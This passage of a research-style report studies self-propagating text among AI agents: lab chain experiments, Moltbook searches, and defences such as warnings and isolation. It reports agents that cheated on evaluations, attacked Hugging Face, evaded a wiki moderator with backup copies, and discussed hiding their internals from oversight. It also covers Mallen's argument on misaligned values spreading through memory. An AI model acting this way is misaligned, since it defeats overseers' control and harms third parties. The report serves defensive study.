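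The search keywords favoured texts that openly asked for copies, so the search could have missed a joke, a phrase or a style of writing that spread. The search also excluded every post about mbc-20, which was reasonable for finding other attempts but removed the most heavily copied text on the site. Some agents may have joined the mbc-20 campaign after reading its posts, and the search could not have detected them.

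### Time, operators and models

The failure to find a lasting chain on Moltbook fits what happened on the researchers' simulated social network. In their experiments with private conversations between agents, by contrast, about half of new agents became hosts. Several features of Moltbook in early 2026 limit how far the Moltbook result applies elsewhere.

The search covers seven weeks, which is little time for small improvements to build up through selection but long enough for a second hop. An agent that checked the site every four hours would have made about 294 checks in that time, and one that checked every half hour about 2,350. Individual agents were often active for less time. Of 629 accounts that Ning Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing more when the study was extended to 14 days. Agents that left so soon would have made few contacts.

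Human operators could have reduced or increased a text's spread. Accounts that only ran scripts could not adopt a text, and their spam competed with other posts for the attention of agents that could. But people could also keep reposting a text that agents ignored, as the operator of the seven accounts apparently did. The askmoltys text failed to sustain itself even with this reposting, which makes the result somewhat stronger evidence against spread.

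Operators also had little need for a text that agents would pass on themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts may be easier than designing a self-propagating text. The most common texts are then the ones operators post most persistently, whether or not agents find them worth repeating. Self-propagating text would have a larger advantage over spam on a network where each agent could reach only a few others.

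The search is also limited to the models that people connected to Moltbook in early 2026. Owners have since gained access to stronger models, which could be better at persuading other agents, better at recognising manipulation, or both. The old posts can't show which effect would be larger.

The posts written since March could provide a better test, especially if researchers knew what each agent had read. Agents download their feeds from Moltbook's servers, so Meta could in principle record which posts each agent received and what it wrote next. Researchers could then compare agents that had seen a phrase with agents on the same model and instructions that had not. If the first group used the phrase more often, the shared model and instructions alone could not explain the difference. Researchers could also follow the phrase from those agents to their own readers to see whether it was passed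 on again.

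## What stops or slows the spread?

About half of new agents in the laboratory chains became hosts, but no text on Moltbook clearly made a second hop. Spread can slow or stop when a model refuses the text, an agent forgets it, a post goes unread or a provider closes an account. These obstacles lower R in different ways, and greater autonomy would weaken some much more than others.

### The parts of R

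Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, model unsafe behaviour that passes between agents as an epidemic. They divide the number of contacts a host makes into how often it passes material on and how long it remains a host. In words:

R = contacts per day × days as a host × p

| Part of R | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Contacts per day | Competing tasks, crowded feeds, rate limits, isolation, the cost of running models |
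| Days as a host | Persuasion by resistant agents, file resets, closed accounts, retired models |
| Transmission probability (p) | Refusal, distrust of the sender, warnings, retraining |

Several weak obstacles can together stop a text that none of them would stop alone, because the parts of R multiply. If a host makes two contacts a day for five days and p is 20%, R is 2. Cutting any one part by 30% lowers R to 1.4, but cutting all three by 30% lowers it to about 0.7.

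### Refusal

Papadopoulos and colleagues found large differences in how readily models took up the action texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a text in its instruction file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was empty. Both models objected to self-replication itself, whatever else the text asked for. The researchers also searched for a harmless text that would spread on Sonnet 4.6, but found none.

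Capability alone does not predict this resistance. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A comparison with the coding teams shows that the content of the text also matters.

| Model | Text about AI supremacy, in coding teams | Action texts, in chains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| GPT-5.4 | Immune | Susceptible |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
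| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

The researchers developed the action texts mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a text tuned to GPT-5.4 might spread better on that model than these did.

Harmful text has to overcome the same training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Developers' work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around that training, therefore lowers p for harmful text. This work gives less protection against harmless text. In the coding teams, texts about harmless causes spread on almost every model.

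A model that refuses a harmful request may still continue harmful work that another agent has begun. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios, including software releases and medical communication. Agents received an ordinary task in one condition and a direct harmful request in another. In the third, their history showed harmful work finished except for the last step, and the new message just told them to continue.

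In the main comparison of four model services, agents caused harm in 0–5% of the ordinary tasks and 40–95% of the inherited ones. The inherited rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than those for direct requests. Each service ran each scenario only once per condition, so a 5-point difference amounts to one scenario. The inherited history also looked like the agent's own earlier work, which probably influences it more than a stranger's message would. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents would have passed the behaviour on. Still, the results suggest that refusal will offer less protection as agents hand each other more unfinished work.

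### Tasks and trust

Papadopoulos and colleagues also varied the situation in which agents met. When agents had a coding task and could fetch more tasks, the text spread less, mostly because hosts forgot about it. A host would start a new session, find the project files from its previous one and continue the work. This appeared as a lower p in the experiment because every meeting counted as a contact, but in ordinary use it would mean fewer contacts.

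Agents with an almost empty instruction file were more susceptible than agents with the default one, but a well-defined character did not reliably protect them. One agent playing a pirate accepted a text and promised, in pirate speech, to pass it on.

In another variation, the researchers told agents that their network regularly connected them to strangers. This made them much more suspicious. One agent objected that it could not verify the sender, that passing the message on would spread something nobody had checked, and that its instruction file was too permanent a place for the message.

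More autonomy could weaken the protection that tasks give, because an agent that wakes every half hour will often have nothing to do. Tasks also protect an agent only from text that competes with them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Some of them found shared storage and turned it into a message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had been given impossible tasks, and the board offered ways to cheat. Some agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined in.

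These agents joined because of their tasks. The 90% figure applies only to the roughly 1,200 agents that had found the board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. An OpenAI researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, which may have made them more receptive. The agents spread a shared plan and the tools for it, so the case provides little evidence about text that merely asks to be copied. But it shows that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, can take up a project from other agents at a very high rate when it seems useful to them.

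### A short warning

Adding a one-paragraph warning to the instruction file worked better than any other change that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried. The unrefined warning described ideas that spread from agent to agent and told agents to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass it on. With it in place, the action texts stopped spreading.

The researchers then searched for texts that could get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the candidates could read full transcripts of earlier attempts. None of the more than 150 texts tested over 15 generations spread beyond one hop, and most failed to persuade even the first agent. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. One version of the cryptocurrency advertisement, which promoted its own spread much more subtly than the original, made the first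 hop about 5% of the time.

Zero successes in 150 independent attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. These 150 texts were not independent, because each generation came from the one before, and the search may have covered only a narrow range of approaches. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that a text built around a jailbreak might get an agent to ignore the warning.

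The warning was effective because every successful text the researchers could produce centred on an explicit instruction to spread, which matched the warning's description. When that instruction was removed, hosts stopped passing the text on. A pattern that agents copy for other reasons could go unnoticed. In the gardening-club example, the "Check this" label spreads because agents see it and find it worth using, and it contains no instruction to pass it on.

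Warnings may also make it harder for agents to work together, as defences against malicious instructions did in earlier experiments that Wu and colleagues cite. An agent that refuses every request to pass something on cannot tell its teammates about a new deadline.

Some warned agents went further and talked hosts out of the text. One former host replaced it with notes on how the text had manipulated it and a reminder to be sceptical of its own files. Such "cures" shorten the time an agent remains a host, and they reduce the number of agents that need a warning. Suppose that each host meets one agent a day, keeps the text for ten days on average and converts half of the unwarned agents it meets. Without warnings, R is 5. If a share v of agents have the warning and half of the meetings with them cure the host, then

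R = 0.5(1 − v) / (0.1 + 0.5v)

R is the number of new hosts per day divided by the daily rate at which hosts lose the text. It falls below 1 once more than 40% of agents have the warning. If warned agents refused the text but never cured other agents, more than 80% would need the warning.

An agent that can edit its instruction file could delete the warning, so more autonomy might weaken this defence. Training can make the defence more durable. Papadopoulos and colleagues think Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if the warning were always in its system prompt.

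### Crowded platforms

The researchers used a simulated social network to test whether text could spread through posts. Six agents running Claude and Gemini models first filled the network with posts and comments. In each trial, a new agent browsed the network, where the latest post contained the self-propagating text, so the agent was sure to see it. If the agent saved the text, the researchers wiped its context, added two hours' worth of new posts and let the agent write a post. No agent's post converted another agent, even when the agents had empty instruction files or the text was harmless.

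On a real site, many agents would never see the post, which would make spread harder than it was in the test. But the test may also have hindered spread, because agents often recognised the same few names when they returned and may have concluded that there was nobody new to tell. Papadopoulos and colleagues still expect spread to be harder on Moltbook than in their simulation. The workaround that succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash, having a program overwrite the instruction file, worked only about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and not at all on Claude Haiku 4.5.

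Crowding limits how many agents read each post, regardless of the size of the site. The average number of readers per post equals the number of posts each agent reads divided by the number it writes. If agents read 100 posts for every one they write, a post gets 100 readers on average. A host that posts the text once must then convert more than 1% of its readers for the number of hosts to grow. If every agent starts posting twice as often without reading more, each post gets half as many readers, so hosts reach no more readers in total. Hosts gain readers only if they post more than other agents do or if the site's ranking favours their posts.

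Rate limits stop hosts from posting far more than everyone else. Identity checks help stop one person from running hundreds of accounts, but they are less useful against self-propagating text, because a genuine agent that picks it up already has a valid account.

Flooding an open platform like Moltbook from hundreds of accounts may be an easier way to spread a message than writing text that propagates itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that self-propagating text is fairly expensive to develop and may fail on other models. An operator can also combine the two methods. In the model used by Wu and colleagues, if R is below 1, each host the operator creates leads to 1/(1 − R) hosts in total, including itself, which is two hosts if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. Effective measures against flooding could therefore make self-propagating text more attractive by comparison.

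### Closing the routes

Software can also block the routes text takes, without relying on a model to detect the danger. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes different controls for different kinds of storage. The software protects instruction files when an agent tries to change them, checks ordinary files when their contents are about to return to the context, and applies separate rules before anything enters long-term memory. When an agent has to read outside material, the software then restricts what the agent can do.

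A more persuasive text would not by itself defeat these controls, but they remove some of the freedom that makes agents useful. For example, OpenClaw lets agents rewrite their own instructions to adapt to their owners, and locking the instruction file prevents that.

Separating agents reduces contact between them, but the separation can be weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues examined 14 cases of publicly documented software for testing agents. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network. A similar transfer failed in Harbor, another testing tool, because each project had its own network. The researchers supplied the network address themselves, so they did not show that agents would find the route on their own.

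The OpenAI agents did find one, which suggests that isolation becomes less reliable as agents get better at exploring their surroundings. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

### What a provider can shut off

Every agent runs on a model, and the model's provider can make a text more expensive to spread or stop its spread. Each message a host writes uses paid computing time, so a text that makes its hosts send many messages may exhaust their owners' budgets or get noticed. Cheaper models weaken this limit. A provider can also close a host's account, but it first has to distinguish the host from the many agents that forward messages for good reasons.

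The end of the Spiral wave in 2025 and 2026 shows how much a provider can do. OpenAI first trained its models not to support "awakened" personas, then rerouted suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat product despite protests from users. Retraining and rerouting lowered p, and retiring the model ended the remaining hosts' access to the weights on which the personas worked best. Some users tried to move their personas to other models, but the copies were usually poor.

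It is hard to tell which measure did most to slow the spread, because they came one after another and interest may have been fading anyway. Retraining alone was probably not enough, since Lopez could still bring out the right kind of persona on ChatGPT 5 about half the time.

OpenAI's success against the personas depended on its full control of GPT-4o's weights and the computers that ran it. The company also had to be willing to act even though some users were attached to the personas. Finally, its success depended on other developers not hosting the personas, whose prompts are still online.

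OpenAI had similar control over its own agents in July 2026. Early on July 12, many of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended their runs. Activity on the board had already dropped sharply by the next day, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### Why a text might come back

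No one can shut down every copy of a downloadable model. Its developer can release a more resistant version, but people can keep running the old one as long as they have the hardware. They can also train the resistance out of a model. Wu and colleagues generated the harmful histories for their experiment with a version of a Qwen model whose refusals had been weakened. Agents built on such models could keep a text circulating after the large providers had blocked it, although they would still need other susceptible agents to pass it to.

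Clearing a network may not work for long either. If R is 1.5 and a clean-up removes 99% of hosts, their number recovers in about 11 or 12 generations, or less than two weeks with daily copying. If ten hosts survive and the number of new hosts per host follows a Poisson distribution, the text is almost certain to return. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expect that operators would have to reset most hosts at once, unless they could also make agents immune. An effective warning would make agents immune and bring R below 1, so the few remaining copies would die out.

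OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the storage system the agents had been using. It restarted the tests the next day, and by the evening of July 8 agents were communicating through the new system. The agent that founded the main board did not know about any earlier one. Nothing had survived the wipe to spread again, but deletion could not stop the same agents in the same situation from soon reinventing the practice.

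Deleting text by hand works especially poorly against fast agents. In June 2026, agents used a German wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations (Fortune, 2026). A moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks, tens of hours altogether, deleting their pages (Business Today, 2026). According to Simon Willison's timeline, the agents noticed on June 19 that the moderator was working in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but resumed briefly in July. Volunteers later found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

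Company networks could give self-propagating text an advantage that it lacks on open forums. An outsider may be able to contact only a customer-service agent, while the agent with access to payments or source code receives messages only from colleagues. The outsider can't flood that agent directly, so a text would have to reach it through several others. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such networks to become more attractive targets as companies use more specialised agents. But the agents in these networks usually have tasks, and the company can give all of them the same warning. In the coding teams, text also usually failed at the second hop when the seeded agent could reach only one teammate.

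### How far the defensive advantage extends

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the contest "heavily favours the defensive side", and that small changes to the warning would probably defeat any text that got past it. Their evidence is good for text containing explicit instructions for agents to copy it. One unrefined warning paragraph withstood a search that, without the warning, had found working texts for three of the four actions. A defender can also add a paragraph to thousands of agents with much less effort than an attacker needs to develop a new text.

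The warning helps only where someone uses it. The researchers expect that most autonomous agents have instruction files similar to OpenClaw's default, which did not contain the warning in their tests. If 10% of agents had the warning, the population would still be far below the 40% threshold in the example with cures. The effect of stronger models depends on whether their ability to persuade other agents improves faster than their ability to resist persuasion, and nobody has measured that.

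The wiki and the message board are a different problem because the agents there spread text without being tricked. They passed on tips that helped with their tasks and worked to keep the channel open. They were stopped by a company that could switch them off, and a warning against self-propagating text would probably not have worked.

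## What kinds of text would selection among agents favour?

A text that relied on people to spread it would lose copies if it left them too ill or distressed to post. Text that passes between agents does not depend on anyone's health, so selection may no longer work against text that harms people. However, models refuse many harmful requests, which favours harmless versions. Models also have tendencies of their own, whose effects can look like selection.

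### Harm and the route of transmission

*Persona Parasitology* bases its argument about harm on a trade-off in biology. A parasite can gain by taking more from its host, but a host that dies too soon won't pass the parasite on. Parasites that spread through long, close contact therefore tend to do less harm than those that can survive outside a host. Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes of transmission.

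| Route | What the person has to do | Harm to people that the route can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a persona | Keep coming back for weeks or months | Low |
| Posting seeds on forums | Function long enough to post | Higher |
| Training data | Upload the text once | Higher still |
| Agent to agent | Nothing | No limit |

Douglas therefore expects more harm from personas that get people to post a lot than from personas in private relationships. The difference might not be simple, because a visibly unwell person makes a poor advocate, while a dramatic breakdown attracts attention.

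Spread between agents rather than people removes one limit on harmful text but does not by itself favour harm. Suppose a harmful version of a text makes people post it twice as often as a milder version does, but exhausts them so that they stop after 10 days instead of 30. Among people, the harmful version's reproduction number, R, would be two-thirds of the milder version's. Among agents, if the harmful version still doubled how often they posted but did not tire them, its R would be twice the milder version's. If the harm brought no extra posts, both versions would have the same R among agents, and selection would favour neither.

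Douglas considers it "pretty unclear" whether text spreading this way would become harmful to people, but points out that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. A microbe that evolved in animals was not selected to be mild in people, so it can be dangerous to them even though it was not selected to harm them. The comparison shows that such harm is possible but not how common it would be, because people notice the animal diseases that cause pandemics and not the many animal microbes that never make anyone ill.

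Some selection against harmful text also remains, because agents have owners. An owner who notices that an agent is neglecting its work or leaking private data can reset it, which shortens the agent's time as a host for the text. This penalises harm that owners notice, but not harm to strangers or harm that takes months to appear.

### Safety training as a filter

In the coding teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The table shows the results when the seeded agent could message the whole team.

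| Idea | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting whales | Spread | Spread | Not compared |
| Moral status of AI | Spread | Spread | Spread on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 32B |
| Dominance of one country | Generally failed | Spread | Not compared |
| AI supremacy | Failed | Spread | Spread on DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B; failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |

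DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception in the test on the moral status of AI, because its agents did not write the idea in their memory files. The researchers attribute this mainly to limited ability.

The comparison puts the harmful texts at a slight disadvantage on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers had developed those texts only on Gemini 3 Flash. But they had searched for harmful texts on Haiku first, and every search failed. They also saw no harmful ideology spread on Haiku in the longer chains.

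Seriously harmful actions were rare, even where the text about AI supremacy spread. In one of 20 trials on Gemini 3 Flash, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud service it ran on. Agents more often wrote files that would keep the text active after a restart. They also commonly talked about converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined, including in conversations between agents that had started with ordinary instructions.

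Safety training can only filter out what a model recognises as harmful, so it favours both harmless text and disguised harmful text over openly harmful text. In an invented example, the transmission probability, p, is 50% for a harmless text, 30% for a disguised harmful one and 5% for an openly harmful one. All three start with the same number of hosts, and every host makes the same number of contacts. After five generations, the disguised text has about 7,800 times as many hosts as the openly harmful one, but the harmless text has about 13 times as many as the disguised one.

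Disguise therefore helps a harmful text, but not enough to beat a harmless rival. The disguised text would need two-thirds more contacts per host to match the rival. An operator could make up the difference by continually reintroducing the text, or the harmful effect could produce more contacts. For example, an agent that drops its owner's work has more time to send messages. The text about whales had this effect on one team, so a text with a harmless subject can still harm the agents' owners.

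Some evidence suggests that disguise helps text spread. The texts that led agents to delete files or run an unknown installer presented these actions as beneficial, and models that accepted this were also more willing to pass the text on. In the 20-hop runs, some altered versions spread better than the originals. Their changes included crediting the text to a named agent, listing the agents that had carried it, softening commands and adding reasons to take part. These changes could make a request seem more trustworthy without making it any safer. The researchers did not test each change separately, and agents often soften text when they retell it, so selection may not explain all of the changes.

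It can also be hard to tell which ideas are benign. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted the text about the moral status of AI as mostly benign. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash that had adopted it discussed a right to examine their own internal workings without outsiders. One expressed concern that describing those workings could lead to their deletion, and another predicted that their ideas would reach future models through training data. A filter that blocks calls for AI supremacy could let this conversation through, even though agents that hid their workings would be harder to oversee. What spreads may also not be visible in the text. In the experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues, a bias towards an animal passed between agents that never mentioned it.

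### Themes that keep coming back

Many of the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed had a similar style, whatever idea or action they promoted. The researchers identified six recurring themes, some of which also appear in the spiral personas. To find out whether selection had produced these themes, they asked Kimi K2.5, the model that had written and revised most of the texts, for ten new texts on each idea or action. They then repeated this with a prompt that avoided language likely to encourage the themes, such as references to context wipes.

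| Theme | New texts, reworded prompt | New texts, original prompt | Texts after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Invented engineering jargon | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" to align | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of texts before any selection and 99% after it, so most of the theme's prevalence came from Kimi's habits and the prompt. Rewording the prompt reduced it to 53%. Persistence is also an obvious subject for a text that has to outlast a context wipe. However, the theme had almost no room to rise from 96%, so this comparison could not have detected much selection for it.

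Talk of a coming convergence changed the most, falling from 50% to 14%. Selection may have removed it, or Kimi may have tended to drop it when revising. These explanations cannot be separated here because the later texts had gone through both selection and repeated revision, and the new ones through neither.

Like Kimi, most of the other models tested linked these themes to spreading ideas. The researchers gave a reworded prompt to five other models, and four of them wrote about consciousness or persistence in 27% to 44% of their texts. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in only 1%.

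The themes could still help a text spread, even if selection did not produce them. In the coding teams, the researchers tested versions without the themes on Gemini 3 Flash, and these spread noticeably less well, especially if the idea was harmful. The rewriting itself could have caused some of this drop, so the researchers also tested rewritten versions that kept two of the themes, and their spread typically fell less.

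Results from the chains were less consistent. Removing the themes usually weakened harmful ideologies, but a text about American dominance spread better without them. For texts that asked agents to carry out an action, the themes made little difference overall, though the cryptocurrency advertisement did much worse without them on Gemini 3 Flash and the installer text did much better without them on Claude Haiku 4.5. New searches that avoided the themes also found texts that spread well. The themes therefore appear to give a real but modest advantage, which may depend on their making harmful content more acceptable.

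Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether the themes make models more inclined to contact others. They calculated the direction in which the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, differed between texts with and without the themes. They then gave each model a passion, such as a love of books, and a tool for messaging other agents, and asked what it wanted to do. Pushing the model's activity in that direction made it send messages substantially more often. This suggests that models associate the themes with sharing, but the themed texts may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, which could produce the same result.

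### What models say to themselves

Similar themes appear when a model talks to a copy of itself, with no rival texts competing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 in open-ended conversation drifted into a state it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn.

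In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same state in newer models. Each of seven models held 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, without a task. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual or symbolic stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Haiku still took up many of the themed texts in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, so a model can be receptive to this kind of language without drifting into it unprompted.

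A single model can also produce some of these themes. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted individual GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. The models reliably reported subjective experience, and newer and larger ones did so more strongly. On the simulated social network, the six agents that wrote the background posts also brought up consciousness and continuity, although nobody had given them a self-propagating text.

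These results give a baseline for judging what agents write. If agents on a network start to discuss consciousness and continuity, the topic may have spread because it is good at spreading, or many agents may have reached it separately. The spread of a phrase or custom that models rarely produce by themselves would be better evidence of selection.

Some models also influence others more than they are influenced. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the debate tended to end in a style characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. In a mixed population, a style could therefore become common because an influential model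 favours it, even if hosts of texts in that style recruit no more new hosts than other hosts do.

Drifting towards spiritual themes does not appear to make models more willing to cause harm. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues put a finished conversation in a model's context and then made hazardous scientific requests, every model with room to improve gave safe responses more often, although GPT-4.1 nano barely changed. The gains were larger after conversations that had reached the spiritual state. However, the spiritual content may have contributed little, because those conversations came mostly from different models than the others did, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

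### A control without selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of selection from those of a model's habits when it rewrites text. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

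In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each output token cost one unit, so an agent lost money if it used more than 100. When an agent went bankrupt, the software chose one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt for a new agent.

The third condition was a neutral control with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with new agents whose prompts were rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Prompts therefore varied and passed to new agents, but performance did not affect which ones survived. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

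| | First round, all conditions | Accuracy market, last round | Token market, last round | Neutral control, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 309–312 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market, but selection may not explain all of that rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control. The control's rise was perhaps due to Claude's tendency to write prompts that encourage more working, but it was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be chance. The accuracy market ended 27 points above the control, a significant difference. Its agents also used more tokens than the control's, but that difference could easily be chance.

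The control probably overstates the effect of rewriting in the accuracy market. It replaced two agents per round, compared with 0.74 in that market, so its prompts were rewritten more. In the token market, turnover was almost the same as in the control, and selection clearly reversed the drift towards longer answers. In eight of the ten runs, all the final prompts descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

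The same design could show where the recurring themes come from. Kimi would revise a pool of texts for as many generations as in the original search, but the software would pick the survivors at random. If talk of convergence still fell from 50% to 14%, Kimi's revisions would explain the drop. If it stayed near 50%, selection would be the better explanation for the drop in the original search.

The token market also shows how text could become harmful without any selection for harm. The market neither penalised nor rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy fell to 10% because prompts that discouraged working also produced more mistakes. The agents could not have planned this, since they had no memory and nobody told them the rules or their results. Similarly, selection for text that makes agents send more messages could make them neglect their owners, if such text also tends to cause neglect.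 Nobody has measured whether it does. In the token market, the researchers' software copied the prompts and the agents never communicated, so the study shows how selection can change prompts but not that agents would spread them.

### Douglas's predictions at the end of 2026

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a different route. For example, some would maintain long relationships, while others spread fast and died out. If personas still looked uniform in late 2026, Douglas would count that as evidence against strong selection. If single personas used several routes at once, that would count against the comparison with parasites.

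There is little evidence of separate strains as of December 2026. This is only weak evidence against them, because finding them would take a new survey like the one in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, and the loss of GPT-4o left fewer personas to study. One Moltbook post counts against the prediction because it combined several routes, though a person may have written it. The post promoted Crustafarianism, asked agents to spread it on Discord, Slack and their owners' social networks, and included the command that overwrote their files. However, texts developed for the coding teams often did poorly in the chains, so a text may have to specialise to spread well.

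Douglas also expected that imagery would change while behaviour that helps personas spread, such as seeking continuity and advocating AI rights, would remain stable. The results are mixed. Continuity was prominent in both the spiral personas and the 2026 texts, but models write about it even without selection. Imagery of echoes and mirrors also came back, which fits Douglas's alternative suggestion that such imagery might help text spread. Advocacy was less stable than Douglas expected, since the text about AI rights lost its position on rights in one chain.

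Douglas predicted that if AI companies suppressed the personas, versions that evaded the measures would appear within months. But OpenAI's measures seem to have ended most of the Spiral wave, though successful evasion would be hard to detect. The laboratory search for texts that could get past a warning also had almost no success.

A clearer case of evasion is the agents on the German wiki, which made backup copies to stay ahead of a moderator. Douglas suggested checking whether evasion looked more like careful reasoning or evolution. This looks like reasoning, because the agents responded directly to the moderator's actions and did not need a long series of failed variants.

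Douglas was least sure of the prediction that harm would split into many mild cases and some severe ones, with fewer in between. Lopez's 2025 survey is a poor baseline for testing it. Lopez considered many cases fairly benign and psychosis the exception, but found people through their public posts and so missed those who kept their personas private. Douglas expected those people to be harmed least, so even a new survey of public posts could not show whether mild cases had become more common.

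## Can shared memory change what agents value?

Most of the text described so far passed between agents that shared little beyond a message or a forum. Copies of one model working for the same company can share much more. They may read the same notes, code and discussions, so a copy that starts work today can pick up what another wrote last month.

A note can change what an agent does without changing what it values. If an agent reads in a note that a client likes short emails, it writes short emails until someone removes the note. An aim looks more like a value if the agent pursues it across many tasks, including ones the note doesn't cover, and even when doing so makes its other aims harder to achieve. Because the weights stay fixed, a value acquired through text belongs to the model and its memory together, and the same model without that memory would not have it.

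### Mallen's argument

In May 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which describes how such a change could become dangerous. Mallen is concerned about misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developer would reject, and especially about scheming, in which it also hides those aims.

The argument starts from the premise that long-term memory is useful. An agent that maintains a large body of code needs to know what earlier copies of itself decided, so developers will probably give it some way to find out. This could be text notes, a shared workspace, stored numbers from the network's internal activity, or regular retraining on recent events.

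An AI can also be aligned in nearly every session and misaligned in a few, and tests before release may miss those few. Suppose one session in 100,000 produces a misaligned note. A test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of finding none, but a company running a million sessions a day would get about ten such notes each day.

Mallen gives the example of an AI that dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Its response is usually trivial, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note that people cannot read, to make later copies care more. Over many copies, the concern could grow until it motivated the AI to seek power over the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data for future models. Mallen grants that this AI's motives might be justifiable.

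Long-term aims may outlast other aims because they give an agent a reason to spread them to other copies of itself. A copy with a long-term aim gains a helper whenever another copy adopts it, almost whatever the aim is, while a copy that only wants a high score on its current task gains nothing if the next copy wants the same. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen therefore considers long-term goals somewhat likely to win when they compete with short-term ones in a shared memory. But an aim spreads this way only if other copies accept it, and the argument does not establish how often they would.

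Mallen's proposed defences include keeping memory readable, clearing or dividing it, and repeating alignment tests throughout a deployment. A copy of the model without access to the shared memory could also monitor the others.

In 2025 Mallen called the risk of misalignment spreading during deployment speculative. A year later, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen called it the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developer, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. An AI that became misaligned during deployment would already have passed its trainers' and auditors' tests honestly, without having to deceive them as an AI that schemed from the start would.

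Mallen's example of spread during a deployment is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. In that case, a character trait spread through public posts, which is quite different from an ambitious aim spreading through memory.

Of the company reports that Mallen reviewed, only Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, discussed misalignment spreading between copies. One of its main reasons for low concern was that the model did not plan carefully or stealthily enough. Mallen largely agreed but expected this reason to stop applying soon.

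### Memes in capable minds

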